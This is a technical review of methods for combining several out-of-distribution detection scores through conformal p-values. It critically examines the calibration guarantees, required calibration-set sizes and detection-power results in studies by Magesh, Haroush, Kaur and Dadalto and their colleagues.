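The first section mentioned that Magesh and colleagues define out-of-distribution inputs in a way that involves the model. If X is an input from the training source and Ŷ is the model's output for it, their null hypothesis is

H₀: (X_test, Y_test) ~ P(X, Ŷ).

This can be false because the image comes from somewhere else, or because the true labels depend on the images in a way the model has not learned.

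Since the true label is unknown, the obvious approach is to use the predicted label in its place and to use the training data in place of the distribution. But a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has Ŷ = Y on nearly every training image, so the reference distribution is then just that of the labelled data and no longer depends on the model. This is a reason to look inside the network, though it doesn't determine what to look at there.

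Taken literally, the definition is also stricter than the criterion used in the experiments. If a network misclassifies 5% of fresh images, its outputs and the true labels have different distributions, so ordinary fresh images violate H₀. The experiments treat every image from the training source as good, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

### Why not add the scores?

The argument against adding scores relies on the Gaussian example described earlier, in which one score rises on bad inputs, the other falls, and the shifts cancel in the sum. Larger shifts do not help. With shifts of 3 and −3, a sum with a false-rejection rate of 5% still catches only 5% of bad inputs. A Simes test abstains whenever either p-value is at most α/2, so it catches at least as many bad inputs as the better score would at half the false-rejection rate, which here means at least 85%.

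The example depends on a score that falls on bad inputs, but Magesh and colleagues assume that their scores tend to rise. A score that does not react at all seems to be a more common problem. Suppose eleven scores are independent and Gaussian, and only one of them rises on bad inputs, by 3. At a false-rejection rate of 5%, the sum detects 23% of bad inputs, while Simes detects at least 65%, or at least 51% with the correction for dependence. Adding the scores works better when the evidence is spread across them. If all eleven rise by 0.5, the sum detects about half of the bad inputs and Bonferroni detects 18%.

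### The algorithm

The test has a target false-rejection rate α and a safety margin ε > 0, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose K scores that tend to be larger on bad images.
2. Compute all K scores for each calibration image and for the new image.
3. Turn each of the new image's scores into a conformal p-value, using the calibration scores of the same kind.
4. Sort the p-values as p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎.
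5. Find m, the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). If there is no such i, m is zero.
6. Abstain if m is at least 1.

Step 5 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for dependence and the extra factor 1 + ε. The procedure returns a list of hypotheses to reject and limits the expected share of these rejections that are false. Here, each hypothesis is that one score follows its usual distribution. On a good image all K hypotheses are true, so any rejection is false. The share of false rejections is then 1 if the procedure rejects anything and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of abstaining.

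Since the test abstains whenever the list is not empty, the length of the list does not matter. The condition m ≥ 1 means only that at least one i satisfies the inequality in step 5, which we can rearrange as

(1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) · min over i of (K/i) · p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ α.

The minimum is the Simes p-value and the sum is Hommel's correction, so the algorithm is the corrected Simes test with one extra factor. With ε = 1, this factor doubles the merged p-value of the bank's message from 0.066 to 0.132. For eleven scores, Hommel's correction and the extra factor together multiply the Simes p-value by 6.04.

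### The theorem and its proof

The extra factor provides a calibration-conditional guarantee, meaning that if the calibration set is large enough, the false-rejection rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof adapts Benjamini and Yekutieli's, and it arrives at the same bound as the points argument for Hommel's correction. Let tⱼ = αj/(C·K) be the j-th threshold. As before, a p-value between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ gets 1/j points, and the false-rejection rate is at most the average number of points on good images. Now fix the calibration set, and let rᵢⱼ be the share of good images whose i-th p-value is at most tⱼ. The average number of points is

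Σᵢ [ rᵢ₁/(1·2) + rᵢ₂/(2·3) + … + rᵢ,K₋₁/((K − 1)·K) + rᵢK/K ].

If every rᵢⱼ were exactly tⱼ, this sum would be α/(1 + ε). The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set, with which some rᵢⱼ are larger than tⱼ. As long as none exceeds (1 + ε)tⱼ, the sum is at most α.

It remains to show that the shares rᵢⱼ are rarely too large. Each rᵢⱼ follows the Beta law from the first section, with parameters aⱼ and n + 1 − aⱼ, where aⱼ is (n + 1)tⱼ rounded down. Vovk connects this law to older results on tolerance regions, including work by Tukey in 1947. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when scores tie, the Beta law becomes a conservative bound, so the argument still holds. The theorem requires n to be large enough that each share exceeds (1 + ε) times its mean, aⱼ/(n + 1), with probability at most δ/K². There are K² shares, so the probability that any of them is too large is at most δ,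 however the scores depend on each other.

### How many calibration images the theorem needs

The experiments used 5,000 calibration images and up to eleven scores, but the paper does not work out whether 5,000 is enough for eleven. It plots the required number of calibration images for five scores and ε = 1, a value it calls conservative. By the same condition, five scores need about 2,500 images for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, half the number used.

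With eleven scores, however, the condition fails for every δ below 1. For α = 0.1 and ε = 1, C is 6.04 and the lowest threshold is t₁ = 0.1/(6.04 × 11) = 0.001505. Multiplying t₁ by 5,001 gives 7.53, which rounds down to 7, so the share of good images below this threshold follows a Beta(7, 4994) distribution with mean 0.0014. The condition requires the probability that this share exceeds twice its mean, 0.0028, to be at most δ/121. That probability is 0.0142, so δ would have to be at least 121 × 0.0142 = 1.72, which is impossible for a probability. With nine scores, the number used for the other network, the condition holds only if δ is at least about 0.57, which gives a guarantee with at most about 43% confidence.

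For eleven scores and δ = 0.1, the calibration set needs about 10,630 images. The first parameter of the Beta distribution is then 16, and the probability that a Beta variable exceeds twice its mean is about 0.00065, below the permitted 0.1/121 = 0.00083. A smaller ε makes the test less conservative but requires more data. With ε = 0.5, the lowest threshold rises to 0.0020, and the calibration set needs more than 25,000 images.

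The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the same proof can give a tighter result. It only requires the share to stay below 2t₁ = 0.0030, rather than below twice the rounded-down mean. It can also allot less than δ/121 to the shares at the higher thresholds, which are very unlikely to double. Adding up the actual probabilities gives a δ of about 0.09, so 5,000 images support a 10% limit with roughly 91% confidence, although the condition stated in the paper does not establish this. Both the condition and this calculation assume that the calibration images are exchangeable with new ones.

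### Calibration images from the training set

That assumption is doubtful here. Magesh and colleagues took the 5,000 calibration images from the training part of each dataset. They computed the averages, covariances and ranges that their scores need from 45,000 other training images. But they describe the networks only as pre-trained, without specifying the images used to train them. For CIFAR-10, the two sets of images together make up the whole training set. If the networks were trained on all of it, as is usual, their training data included every calibration image.

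There is circumstantial evidence that the networks were public. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They released the networks they tested it on, and later studies reused them. Their basic score separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.9392. Magesh and colleagues report a similar value, 0.9386, for the same score, datasets and architecture, which suggests, but does not prove, that they used the same network.

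A network tends to be more confident on images it was trained on, and the features of those images tend to lie closer to the centre of their class. If they were used for calibration, the calibration scores would be too low, the test would abstain too often on good new images, and neither the theorem nor the Beta calculation would apply.

Magesh and colleagues measured the false-rejection rate, and it stayed within the theoretical limit for both datasets and both networks. They call the limit conservative in some settings, such as DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and tight in others, such as ResNet34 on SVHN. A tight limit is surprising for such a conservative test. With eleven scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the false-rejection rate should be about 1.7%, whether the scores are independent or copies of one another. Even with a negligible ε, it would be only 3.3%. A rate near 10% would require a very unusual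 kind of dependence, or calibration images that score lower than fresh ones. Anyone relying on the theorem should also keep the calibration images out of the network's training.

### Detection power

The experiments used two standard architectures of the time, ResNet34 and DenseNet. The good images came from CIFAR-10 or from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The bad images came from the other of the two datasets and from ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, which contain photographs of objects and scenes. The test used three kinds of score.

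The Mahalanobis scores come from several layers of the network, five in ResNet34 and four in DenseNet, with one score per layer.

The Gram scores come from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019). Each layer of an image network has many channels, which respond to different patterns, and a Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together. For each class, Sastry and Oore store the smallest and largest value of every matrix entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, they look up the ranges for its predicted class and add up the relative amounts by which its entries fall outside them. An image that the network classifies as a dog gets a high score if its chann, or pairs of channels, respond together differently than they do for the training images classified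 as dogs. Magesh and colleagues again used one score per layer.

The energy score is −T log Σ exp(zᵢ/T), where the zᵢ are the network's logits (its raw outputs before the softmax) and T is a temperature parameter. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates the score's advantage over softmax confidence with two images, one from the training distribution and one from outside it. Their softmax confidences are almost the same, at 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.2 and −7.1.

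That makes eleven scores for ResNet34 and nine for DenseNet. (Some of the formulas printed in the paper need correcting before use. The Mahalanobis score has the wrong sign for a score that should be large on bad images, and the Gram score has its inequalities reversed compared with Sastry and Oore's.)

The next table gives detection power, in per cent, at a false-rejection rate of 10%, with CIFAR-10 as the source of good images. The Mahalanobis column shows results using only the network's penultimate layer, and the Gram column shows results using the sum over layers. The last three columns show results from combining all eleven or nine scores.

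| Network and bad images | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy | "Naive averaging" | Bonferroni | Corrected Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, SVHN | 82.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 85.5 | 92.3 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| ResNet34, LSUN | 91.0 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| ResNet34, iSUN | 90.0 | 95.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 83.3 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
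| DenseNet, ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 84.1 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 83.8 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| DenseNet, iSUN | 83.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 81.7 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

The merged test beats the best of the three single scores in every row, by 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points. More importantly, it can be used without knowing in advance which single score will be best. Energy is the weakest of the three in every row for ResNet34. For DenseNet it is the strongest on three collections, but it misses more than half of the house numbers. The merged test never falls below 94.6%.

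Magesh and colleagues also recorded which hypotheses the procedure rejected. In ResNet34, the Mahalanobis scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 and the Gram score from layer 5 often flagged images from ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, but not images of house numbers. Both scores from layer 4 were more useful for house numbers than for the other collections. This supports merging the scores with a rule that can flag an image when only a few scores are extreme.

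With SVHN as the source of good images, the merged test caught between 95.2% and 100% of the bad ones. Adding scores could also lower the detection rate. For DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as the bad images, the four Mahalanobis scores alone caught 97.6%, but all nine scores together caught 95.2%. The rate fell because the Gram and energy scores were weak on this pair and every extra score makes the thresholds stricter.

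These figures are for a realised false-rejection rate of 10%, which is generally not the rate at the theorem's thresholds. If a test set to guarantee a rate of at most 10% rejects only about 2% of good images, it will also catch fewer bad ones than the table shows. The doubts about the calibration images affect the table less than the theorem, because the table compares all methods at the same realised rate.

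### How strong were the competitors?

The Mahalanobis baseline is the weakest version of that method. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Lee and colleagues raised its AUROC from 0.939 to 0.983 by slightly altering each image before scoring it, to 0.984 by instead combining layers with learned weights, and to 0.991 by doing both. The merged test of Magesh and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.978 on this pair. They left out the learned weights because fitting them normally requires examples of bad images, which their own method does not need. That restriction is fair, but because of it the table does not show that the merged test beats the Mahalanobis method at its best.

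The energy baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Magesh and colleagues set the temperature to 100, and their printed formula uses softmax outputs instead of logits. If they did use logits, the energy at such a high temperature is nearly a constant minus the average logit. Adding the same number to all logits changes this average but not the softmax, and so not the usual training loss. Training therefore gives the average logit little meaning, which could help explain the erratic results.

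The column labelled "naive averaging" matters most for judging whether p-values are worth using, but the label is misleading because the method doesn't average the scores. It compares each score with its own threshold and abstains if at least half exceed theirs, i.e., six of eleven or five of nine. This majority vote ignores how extreme each score is, and it fails when only a few layers react, as with house numbers in ResNet34. The gap between 81.1% and 97.1% shows that requiring a majority is a poor rule, but it is little evidence of how well averaging scores on a common scale would work.

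The paper does contain one such comparison, though it does not present it as one. The Gram baseline, from Sastry and Oore, is a normalised sum. It divides each layer's Gram deviation by its average on held-out good images and then adds up the layers. Magesh and colleagues also ran their own test on the Gram scores alone, so both methods combine the same information. On CIFAR-10, their results never differ by more than half a percentage point. On SVHN, merging p-values is better by 0.2 to 3.1 points. For scores of the same kind, a normalised sum therefore did about as well in most cases. The p-values were more useful for combining different kinds of score, but the paper did not test a normalised sum there.

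The advantage over Bonferroni is small, at 0.7 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it is almost zero except when the bad images come from CIFAR-10. Because the false-rejection rates are matched, the correction factors cancel out, and the comparison is between the plain Simes value and the smallest p-value. The factors do matter at the thresholds that give the guarantee. With eleven scores, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the Bonferroni version abstains if any p-value is at most 0.0045. Corrected Simes requires one p-value of at most 0.0015, two of at most 0.0030, three of at most 0.0045 or four of at most 0.0060, and so on. Bonferroni also abstains whenever one of the first three conditions holds, so corrected Simes can abstain alone only if at least four of the eleven p-values are small.

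Bonferroni also needs far less calibration data, because its thresholds involve only one share per score. The corresponding condition in the paper requires slightly under 2,000 images for eleven scores and δ = 0.1. With the 5,000 images used, the condition holds for a δ of about 0.001. Bonferroni would therefore have been the better choice for getting the formal guarantee from this experiment's data, unless bad images usually raised four or more scores at once.

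AUROC would not show some of these differences. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Bonferroni and the single Mahalanobis score have the same AUROC of 0.967, but at a 10% false-rejection rate Bonferroni detects 91.1% of the house-number images and the Mahalanobis score detects 93.0%. Magesh and colleagues prefer detection power at a fixed rate because of discrepancies like this.

### CIFAR-100

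The results are less consistent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Magesh and colleagues left out the energy score because they expected softmax outputs to be unreliable with so many classes. The table again gives detection power in per cent at a 10% false-rejection rate, and the last column shows the results of combining all the Mahalanobis and Gram scores.

| Network and bad images | Mahalanobis | Gram | Gram layers merged | All scores merged |
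|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, SVHN | 61.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 35.0 | 82.4 | 74.4 | 85.6 |
| ResNet34, LSUN | 34.0 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 84.8 |
| ResNet34, iSUN | 36.0 | 83.2 | 53.7 | 99.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 62.2 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 70.8 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 89.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 92.2 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| DenseNet, iSUN | 88.9 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 99.9 |

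The full merged test still outperforms both single scores in seven of the eight rows, but its power now ranges from 71% to almost 100%. The near-perfect results on iSUN are hard to interpret, because on CIFAR-10 the results for iSUN were similar to those for ImageNet and LSUN, and the paper does not explain why iSUN should be so much easier here.

For ResNet34, merging the Gram layers through p-values is 8 to 29 points worse than summing them. A sum has the advantage when many layers react moderately and none reacts strongly. That may have happened here, but the paper does not report each layer's power for CIFAR-100. The full merged test loses in only one row, DenseNet on house numbers. There the Gram sum alone detects 77.9% of the bad images, while adding the weaker Mahalanobis scores brings the merged test down to 70.8%.

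## Calibrating the merged score itself

The merging rules described so far use a formula to turn a statistic into a p-value, and the formula has to allow for dependence between the scores or assume they are independent. The bank can avoid the formula by computing the merged statistic for its calibration messages as well. Its new message had a Fisher statistic of 19.1. If 24 of the 999 calibration messages have a statistic at least that large, the p-value is (1 + 24)/1,000 = 0.025, and the bank abstains at the 5% level. The bank doesn't need to know how dependent the three scores are, because the count already reflects it. About 4 calibration messages would reach 19.1 if the scores were independent, and about 42 if they were copies of one another.

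### Why dependence between scores does not matter

The fused score is T = h(S₁, …, S_K), where h is any function the bank fixed before using the calibration messages. Each message's fused score depends only on that message, and h is the same for all messages, so reordering the messages only reorders the fused scores. If the messages are exchangeable, then the fused scores are too. The rank argument from the first section therefore applies to T, so the p-value of a good message is at most t with probability at most t.

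The scores of one message may depend on each other in any way, because h reduces them to a single number before any messages are compared in the proof. The same guarantee holds whether h is Fisher's formula, a mean of z-values or a logistic regression trained on other data.

After calibration, only the order of the fused scores matters. Fisher's statistic, the product of the p-values, and their geometric mean all rank messages in the same order, so they give the same test. Hommel's correction to Simes has no effect, since multiplying every merged value by 1.83 does not change the order. The choice of fusion function h still determines the detection power. If the bank adds two scores whose shifts cancel, the calibrated test has the right false-rejection rate but no useful power.

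### Using the calibration set twice

Fisher's formula takes p-values as inputs, and the bank needs reference messages to compute them. The proof fails if the bank ranks each score against the calibration set, merges the resulting p-values, and then ranks the merged value against the same set. Each calibration message counts itself when its scores are ranked, so the usual formula gives it a p-value of at least 2/(n + 1), while the new message can get 1/(n + 1).

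Suppose the bank has 99 calibration messages and eleven independent scores, and it uses the smallest p-value as the fused score. A good new message exceeds all 99 on at least one score with probability 1 − 0.99¹¹, or 10.5%. Its smallest p-value is then 0.01, while no calibration message has one below 0.02, so its final p-value is also 0.01. A nominal 1% test would therefore reject 10.5% of good messages.

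With three independent scores, 999 messages and a 5% threshold, the false-rejection rate would be only about 5.1%. The error is most serious with many scores, few calibration inputs and a low threshold. Learning the combination on the calibration set can cause a more serious error, because a flexible model can make those inputs look ordinary.

### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to split the data. The bank could use 500 messages to turn scores into p-values and the other 499 to calibrate the merged value. The first group fixes h, including its ranking step, before the second group is used, so the proof applies. The first group does not have to be exchangeable with new messages. If its p-values are inaccurate, h may have less power, but the proof still applies. The bank can therefore use training messages to compute the p-values and keep all 999 calibration messages for calibrating the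 merged value.

The other repair is to rank within a pooled set. The bank adds the new message to the 999 calibration messages and gives every message in the pool a p-value for each score, which is the share of the 1,000 messages that score at least as high. The new message's p-values stay the same, because the usual formula already counts it. The bank then merges each message's p-values into a fused score and ranks the fused scores. Each fused score now depends on the whole pool, but the procedure treats all 1,000 messages alike, so reordering the messages only reorders their fused scores. In the example with 99 messages, the calibration messages that rank first on other scores now also have p-values of 0.01, so the new message ties with up to ten of them.

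*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that covers both repairs. The method puts some of the known good inputs in a first group, and the rest of them in a second group with the new inputs. The score function may use the first group in any way, and the second as long as reordering that group leaves the function unchanged. The fused score can therefore even be the output of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Such a classifier can learn almost nothing from a single new input, so the method is mainly useful for batches.

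Alami and colleagues use the pooled approach to combine several models. They divide each score by the pooled mean, which treats the calibration inputs and the new one alike, so they can add the ratios and rank the sums without splitting the data. They test each candidate label for an image and keep those the test does not reject, so a better method keeps fewer labels. With five networks on CIFAR-10 and a target of 95% coverage (keeping the true label 95% of the time), the best single network kept 1.53 labels on average and the pooled sum kept 1.31. A competing method with learned weights, which has to split the calibration data, kept 1.29. Avoiding the split brought no visible gain here, although it may matter more with less data.

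They also tested a version that raises the ratios to a power before adding them, and chose the power that gave the shortest label lists on the test images. This reduced the average list length to 1.28. However, their coverage theorem assumes a fixed function, so it doesn't apply when the power is chosen this way, which treats test images differently from calibration images. The measured coverage still stayed close to the target, at 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 94.8% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The theorem would apply if the power were chosen on separate data.

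Simulation can replace the second calibration step in a related problem, where several observations share a label. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) builds a score from the observations' ordered p-values and calibrates it on simulated p-values. This is possible because the joint distribution of the p-values is known. In *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) prove that when several exchangeable inputs share a calibration set and no scores tie, this distribution depends only on the numbers of calibration and new inputs. With several scores for one input, the joint distribution also depends on how the scores are related, for example whether they are copies or independent, so the bank needs real messages to calibrate the merged score.

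### The costs compared with Bonferroni

With eleven scores at the 1% level, Bonferroni needs at least 1,099 calibration inputs before it can abstain. A calibrated fused score needs only 1/α − 1, or 99, however many scores go into it. With exactly 99, though, the bank would abstain only if the new message's fused score exceeded those of all 99 calibration inputs.

The pooled method can also give a smaller p-value than Bonferroni from the same data. Suppose the fused score is the smallest of the K p-values, and r is the new message's best rank on any score. At most r messages in the pool rank that high on each score, so at most K·r rank that high on at least one. The calibrated p-value is therefore at most K·r/(n + 1), which is the Bonferroni value. For the bank's message, r is 12 and Bonferroni gives 0.036. If the twelve most extreme messages on each of the three scores include only 26 different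 messages, the calibrated p-value is 0.026.

This is below the Simes value of 0.036, the minimum for a symmetric rule that is valid under any dependence and uses only the three p-values. The calibrated test can go lower because it also uses the scores of the other messages, which contain information about the dependence.

Splitting leaves fewer messages for the final step. With 499 instead of 999, the standard deviation of the realised false-rejection rate at a 5% threshold rises from about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. Pooling avoids this, but Gazin and colleagues point out that scores adapted to the pooled data are exchangeable but not independent, so the Beta law from the first section and the calibration-conditional guarantees based on it no longer apply. The practical difference is probably small, because adding one new message moves each calibration rank by at most one place.

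Bonferroni keeps one advantage because each p-value can come from a different calibration set. The bank could use it even with a supplier's detector that returns only a p-value. To calibrate a fused score, the bank must be able to run every detector on the same messages.

### Merging the channels and layers of an image network

Haroush and colleagues, in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, apply this idea to thousands of statistics at once. Each channel of a convolutional network produces a map of how strongly it responds to different parts of the image. Their detector, MaSF (for Max-Simes-Fisher), works as follows:

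1. Take the largest value in each channel's map.
2. Compare it with the values for training images of the class that the network predicts, and convert it to a p-value that is small if the value is unusually high or unusually low.
3. Merge the p-values of each layer's channels with Simes.
4. Merge the layers' results with Fisher's formula.
5. Rank the Fisher statistic among those of images from the same class that played no part in training.

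The first four steps define h, and only step 5 needs fresh images. Fisher's usual threshold would be wrong here because the layers of these networks are strongly correlated, but the ranking in step 5 makes that threshold unnecessary.

The network's own prediction determines the comparison class, which complicates the guarantee. If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat, the test compares the dog with cats and may reject it. Haroush and colleagues bound the false-rejection rate by αa + (1 − a), where a is the network's accuracy. For α = 5% and an accuracy of 95%, this is 9.75%. Their proof assumes that correctly classified images are rejected no more often than their class as a whole. Without this assumption, the bound is α + (1 − a), or 10%. They also offer a test that rejects an image only if its p-value is at most α for every class, which keeps the rate at or below α. It would be simpler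 to compare the image with held-out images that the network assigned to the same class, whether correctly or not. Vovk's result on categories that depend on the model would then give a rate of at most α.

They tested MaSF on 18 combinations of network, good images and bad images, using the networks that Lee and colleagues released. At a false-rejection rate of 5%, it detected 96.4% of bad images on average, compared with 94.9% for the Gram method, 86.1% for Mahalanobis and 46.7% for softmax confidence. The best version that used a single layer near the end of the network detected only 64.7%. MaSF was also much faster than the Gram method. On a small network for mobile devices, computing its statistics took slightly less time than running the network, while computing the Gram statistics took more than thirty times as long as running the network.

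The choice of merging rules affected power, even though calibration would make any of them valid. Using Simes for both channels and layers, or Fisher for both, lowered the average to 95.3%. Using Fisher for channels and Simes for layers lowered it to 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues infer that a bad image affects many layers, but that within a layer either few channels react or the channels are strongly correlated. Correlation still reduces power after calibration because it makes the Fisher statistic vary more on good images. They suggest this is why the Gram method sometimes beats MaSF on DenseNet, where even distant layers are correlated. MaSF was also weaker than plain softmax confidence when CIFAR-10 supplied the good images and CIFAR-100 the bad ones, or the reverse. The two datasets look alike, so the early layers may add mostly noise.

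The headline figures carry no guarantee, because all reference distributions came from training images, to match earlier studies. A repeat of the test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN corrected this by using 800 held-out images per class for step 5 and another 200 to check the result. The p-values of good images were close to uniform. Average detection power over the twelve combinations was 98.1%, the same as without the separate images, so making the calibration valid did not measurably reduce power. The repeat left out CIFAR-100 because it has too few held-out images per class.

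### CODiT: random transformations of a time series

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) also merges p-values with Fisher's formula, but uses the formula's own threshold. It is designed to detect strange sequences in which a single frame can look normal, such as a car skidding or a camera stuck on one frame.

They train a network to recognise whether someone has doubled a short video's speed, shuffled its frames, reversed them, reversed only the second half, or left them alone. The score is the network's error on this task. If a camera is stuck, reversing or shuffling the identical frames changes nothing, so the network cannot identify the alteration reliably. For each new window of 16 frames, the algorithm applies a randomly drawn alteration, computes the error and converts it to a conformal p-value. It repeats this 20 times, merges the 20 p-values with Fisher's formula, and abstains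 if the result is below the chosen limit.

CODiT separated good from bad windows well in a driving simulator. Its AUROC was 0.997 for fog, compared with 0.861 for the best competitor, and 0.989 at night, compared with 0.956. For snow it came second, with 0.967 against 0.975. On walking patterns of patients with neurodegenerative diseases, it reached 0.839 overall, compared with 0.762 for a simple baseline, but did worse than the baseline on one of the three diseases. AUROC depends only on the order of the merged values, so these results hold whether or not the p-values are independent.

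The guarantee depends on independence. Kaur and colleagues argue that the 20 p-values are independent because they independently draw the alterations and a fresh calibration set for each p-value. But all 20 come from the same window. For a given window x, let m(x) be the average of −2 ln p over the random draws. Even if the calibration sets were fully independent, the covariance between two of Fisher's terms would equal the variance of m(x) across good windows, which is zero only if every good window has the same average. For example, the network might perform poorly under most alterations of a normal drive on an unusually empty road, and all 20 p-values would then tend to be low. The calibration sets are a second source of dependence, since they all come from the same 13 recorded drives.

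The next table shows how often a nominal 5% test would reject good windows, depending on the correlation between the logarithms of the p-values. The middle column uses Brown's approximation, and all columns assume large calibration sets.

| Number of p-values | Independent | Correlation of 0.05 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 5% | 23% | 31% |

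Kaur and colleagues measured the false-rejection rate on real videos of cars, but with only five p-values per window. With 14 calibration windows, one from each recording, the rate was well below the limit. This is weak evidence of independence, because so few calibration windows make the p-values coarse. Even if the five p-values were independent, a nominal 5% test would reject only about 0.5% of good windows, so moderate dependence could go unnoticed. With about 862 overlapping windows, the average rate was close to the limit, but five repetitions are too few to reliably distinguish 5% from 6%. The main results also use more p-values, 20 for video and 100 for walking patterns, and the same correlation would raise the false-rejection rate much more there.

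With only 13 calibration drives, each p-value is at least 1/14, yet Fisher's formula can merge 20 of them to less than one in ten million. Calibrating the merged score would give a more trustworthy result. The detector could average the network's error over 20 random alterations, do the same for one window from each calibration drive, and rank the averages. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/14, or 7.1%, so the test could never abstain at the 5% level, which requires at least 19 drives.

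*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a detector for specialised language models, avoids the independence assumption in another way. It applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a layer, to get one p-value from each of several layers, then merges them with the averages of Vovk and Wang. These averages are valid under any dependence between the p-values. However, the merged p-values are not uniformly distributed, although the paper claims they are, and the test may reject far fewer good inputs than its limit allows.

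## Fisher's method with fourteen detectors on ImageNet

Calibration makes any fused score valid, including a plain average, so p-values are worth using only if they detect more bad inputs. Magesh and colleagues compared p-values with a normalised sum, but only for scores of one kind. Dadalto and colleagues made a more direct comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They merged the p-values of fourteen detectors in seven ways, and also combined the same detectors' scores after simpler forms of rescaling.

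### From fourteen scores to one statistic

The detectors include the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, softmax confidence and the energy score. Their values differ in units and also in the shape of their distributions. Dadalto and colleagues point out that converting each score to a z-score, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, leaves skewness and multiple peaks in place. They use quantile normalisation instead, which replaces each score with its rank among r reference images. With scores oriented so that larger means more suspicious, this gives

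p = (number of reference images scoring at least as high) / r.

This is the conformal p-value without the 1s added to its numerator and denominator, so it can be 0, and a single p-value of 0 makes Fisher's statistic F infinite. The test then rejects the image at any threshold, regardless of the other thirteen p-values. With 999 reference images, this would happen to up to 1.4% of good images, and no threshold could bring the false-rejection rate below that share. Adding the 1s back makes the smallest possible p-value 0.001, which adds 13.8 to F. Thirteen unremarkable detectors add about 26, for a total of 39.8, just below the 5% threshold of 41.3 for fourteen independent p-values.

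The detectors are not independent, so the paper applies Brown's correction, using the mean and variance of F on good images. If every pair of log p-values had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected threshold would be about 68. By the same approximation, the uncorrected threshold of 41.3 would reject about 21% of good images.

The printed decision rule appears to reverse the direction of rejection. It reports a shift when G(F) ≤ α, where G is the distribution function of the scaled chi-squared distribution and α is the desired acceptance rate. The inequality should be G(F) > α, because bad images have large values of F, so G(F) is close to 1 for them. With α = 0.95, the printed rule would reject the 95% of good images that look most ordinary and accept the rest. The mistake probably arose because the individual scores are low for suspicious images in the paper's notation, whereas F is high. The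 reported results evidently used the right direction, since the wrong one would have turned an AUROC of 89.8% into 10.2%.

The choice of reference images also matters, because the method allows them to come from the training set, which risks the same bias as the calibration images of Magesh and colleagues. Brown's correction cannot remove this bias. The risk is real for the main network, ResNet-50, which classifies 87.5% of its training images correctly but only 76.1% of the validation images.

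### An advantage of half a point

The good images were the 50,000 that ImageNet provides for testing. The bad ones came from eight collections that other researchers had cleared of images overlapping with ImageNet's classes. These bad images range from close relatives of ImageNet's classes to plants, landscapes and surface textures. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50, in per cent, averaged over the eight collections.

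| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8 |
| Stouffer | 89.6 |
| Mean of quantiles | 89.3 |
| Mean of z-scores | 89.3 |
| Simes | 89.2 |
| Mean of min-max scores | 89.1 |
| Smallest p-value | 88.5 |
| Best single detector (MaxCos) | 88.4 |
| Largest p-value | 86.5 |

Min-max scores place each detector's lowest reference value at 0 and its highest at 1. MaxCos is based on cosine similarity.

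Fisher's method correctly ranks 89.8% of random pairs of one good and one bad image, and the mean of z-scores ranks 89.3% correctly. Combining the detectors matters far more than choosing between these two methods. The fourteen detectors average 83.7% individually, so the mean of z-scores already achieves 5.6 of the 6.1 points that Fisher's method gains over that average.

The half point also depends heavily on one collection, textures. Compared with the mean of quantiles, Fisher's method gains 2.0 points on textures and 1.0 on landscapes, but loses 0.3 on each of two others. Without textures, its average advantage would be 0.3 points. A few detectors reach AUROCs of about 98% on textures, while others are much weaker. This suits rules that respond to the smallest p-values, and both Simes and taking the smallest p-value beat Fisher's method there. Dadalto and colleagues give no error margins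 for these figures, and a difference this small might not carry over to another set of collections.

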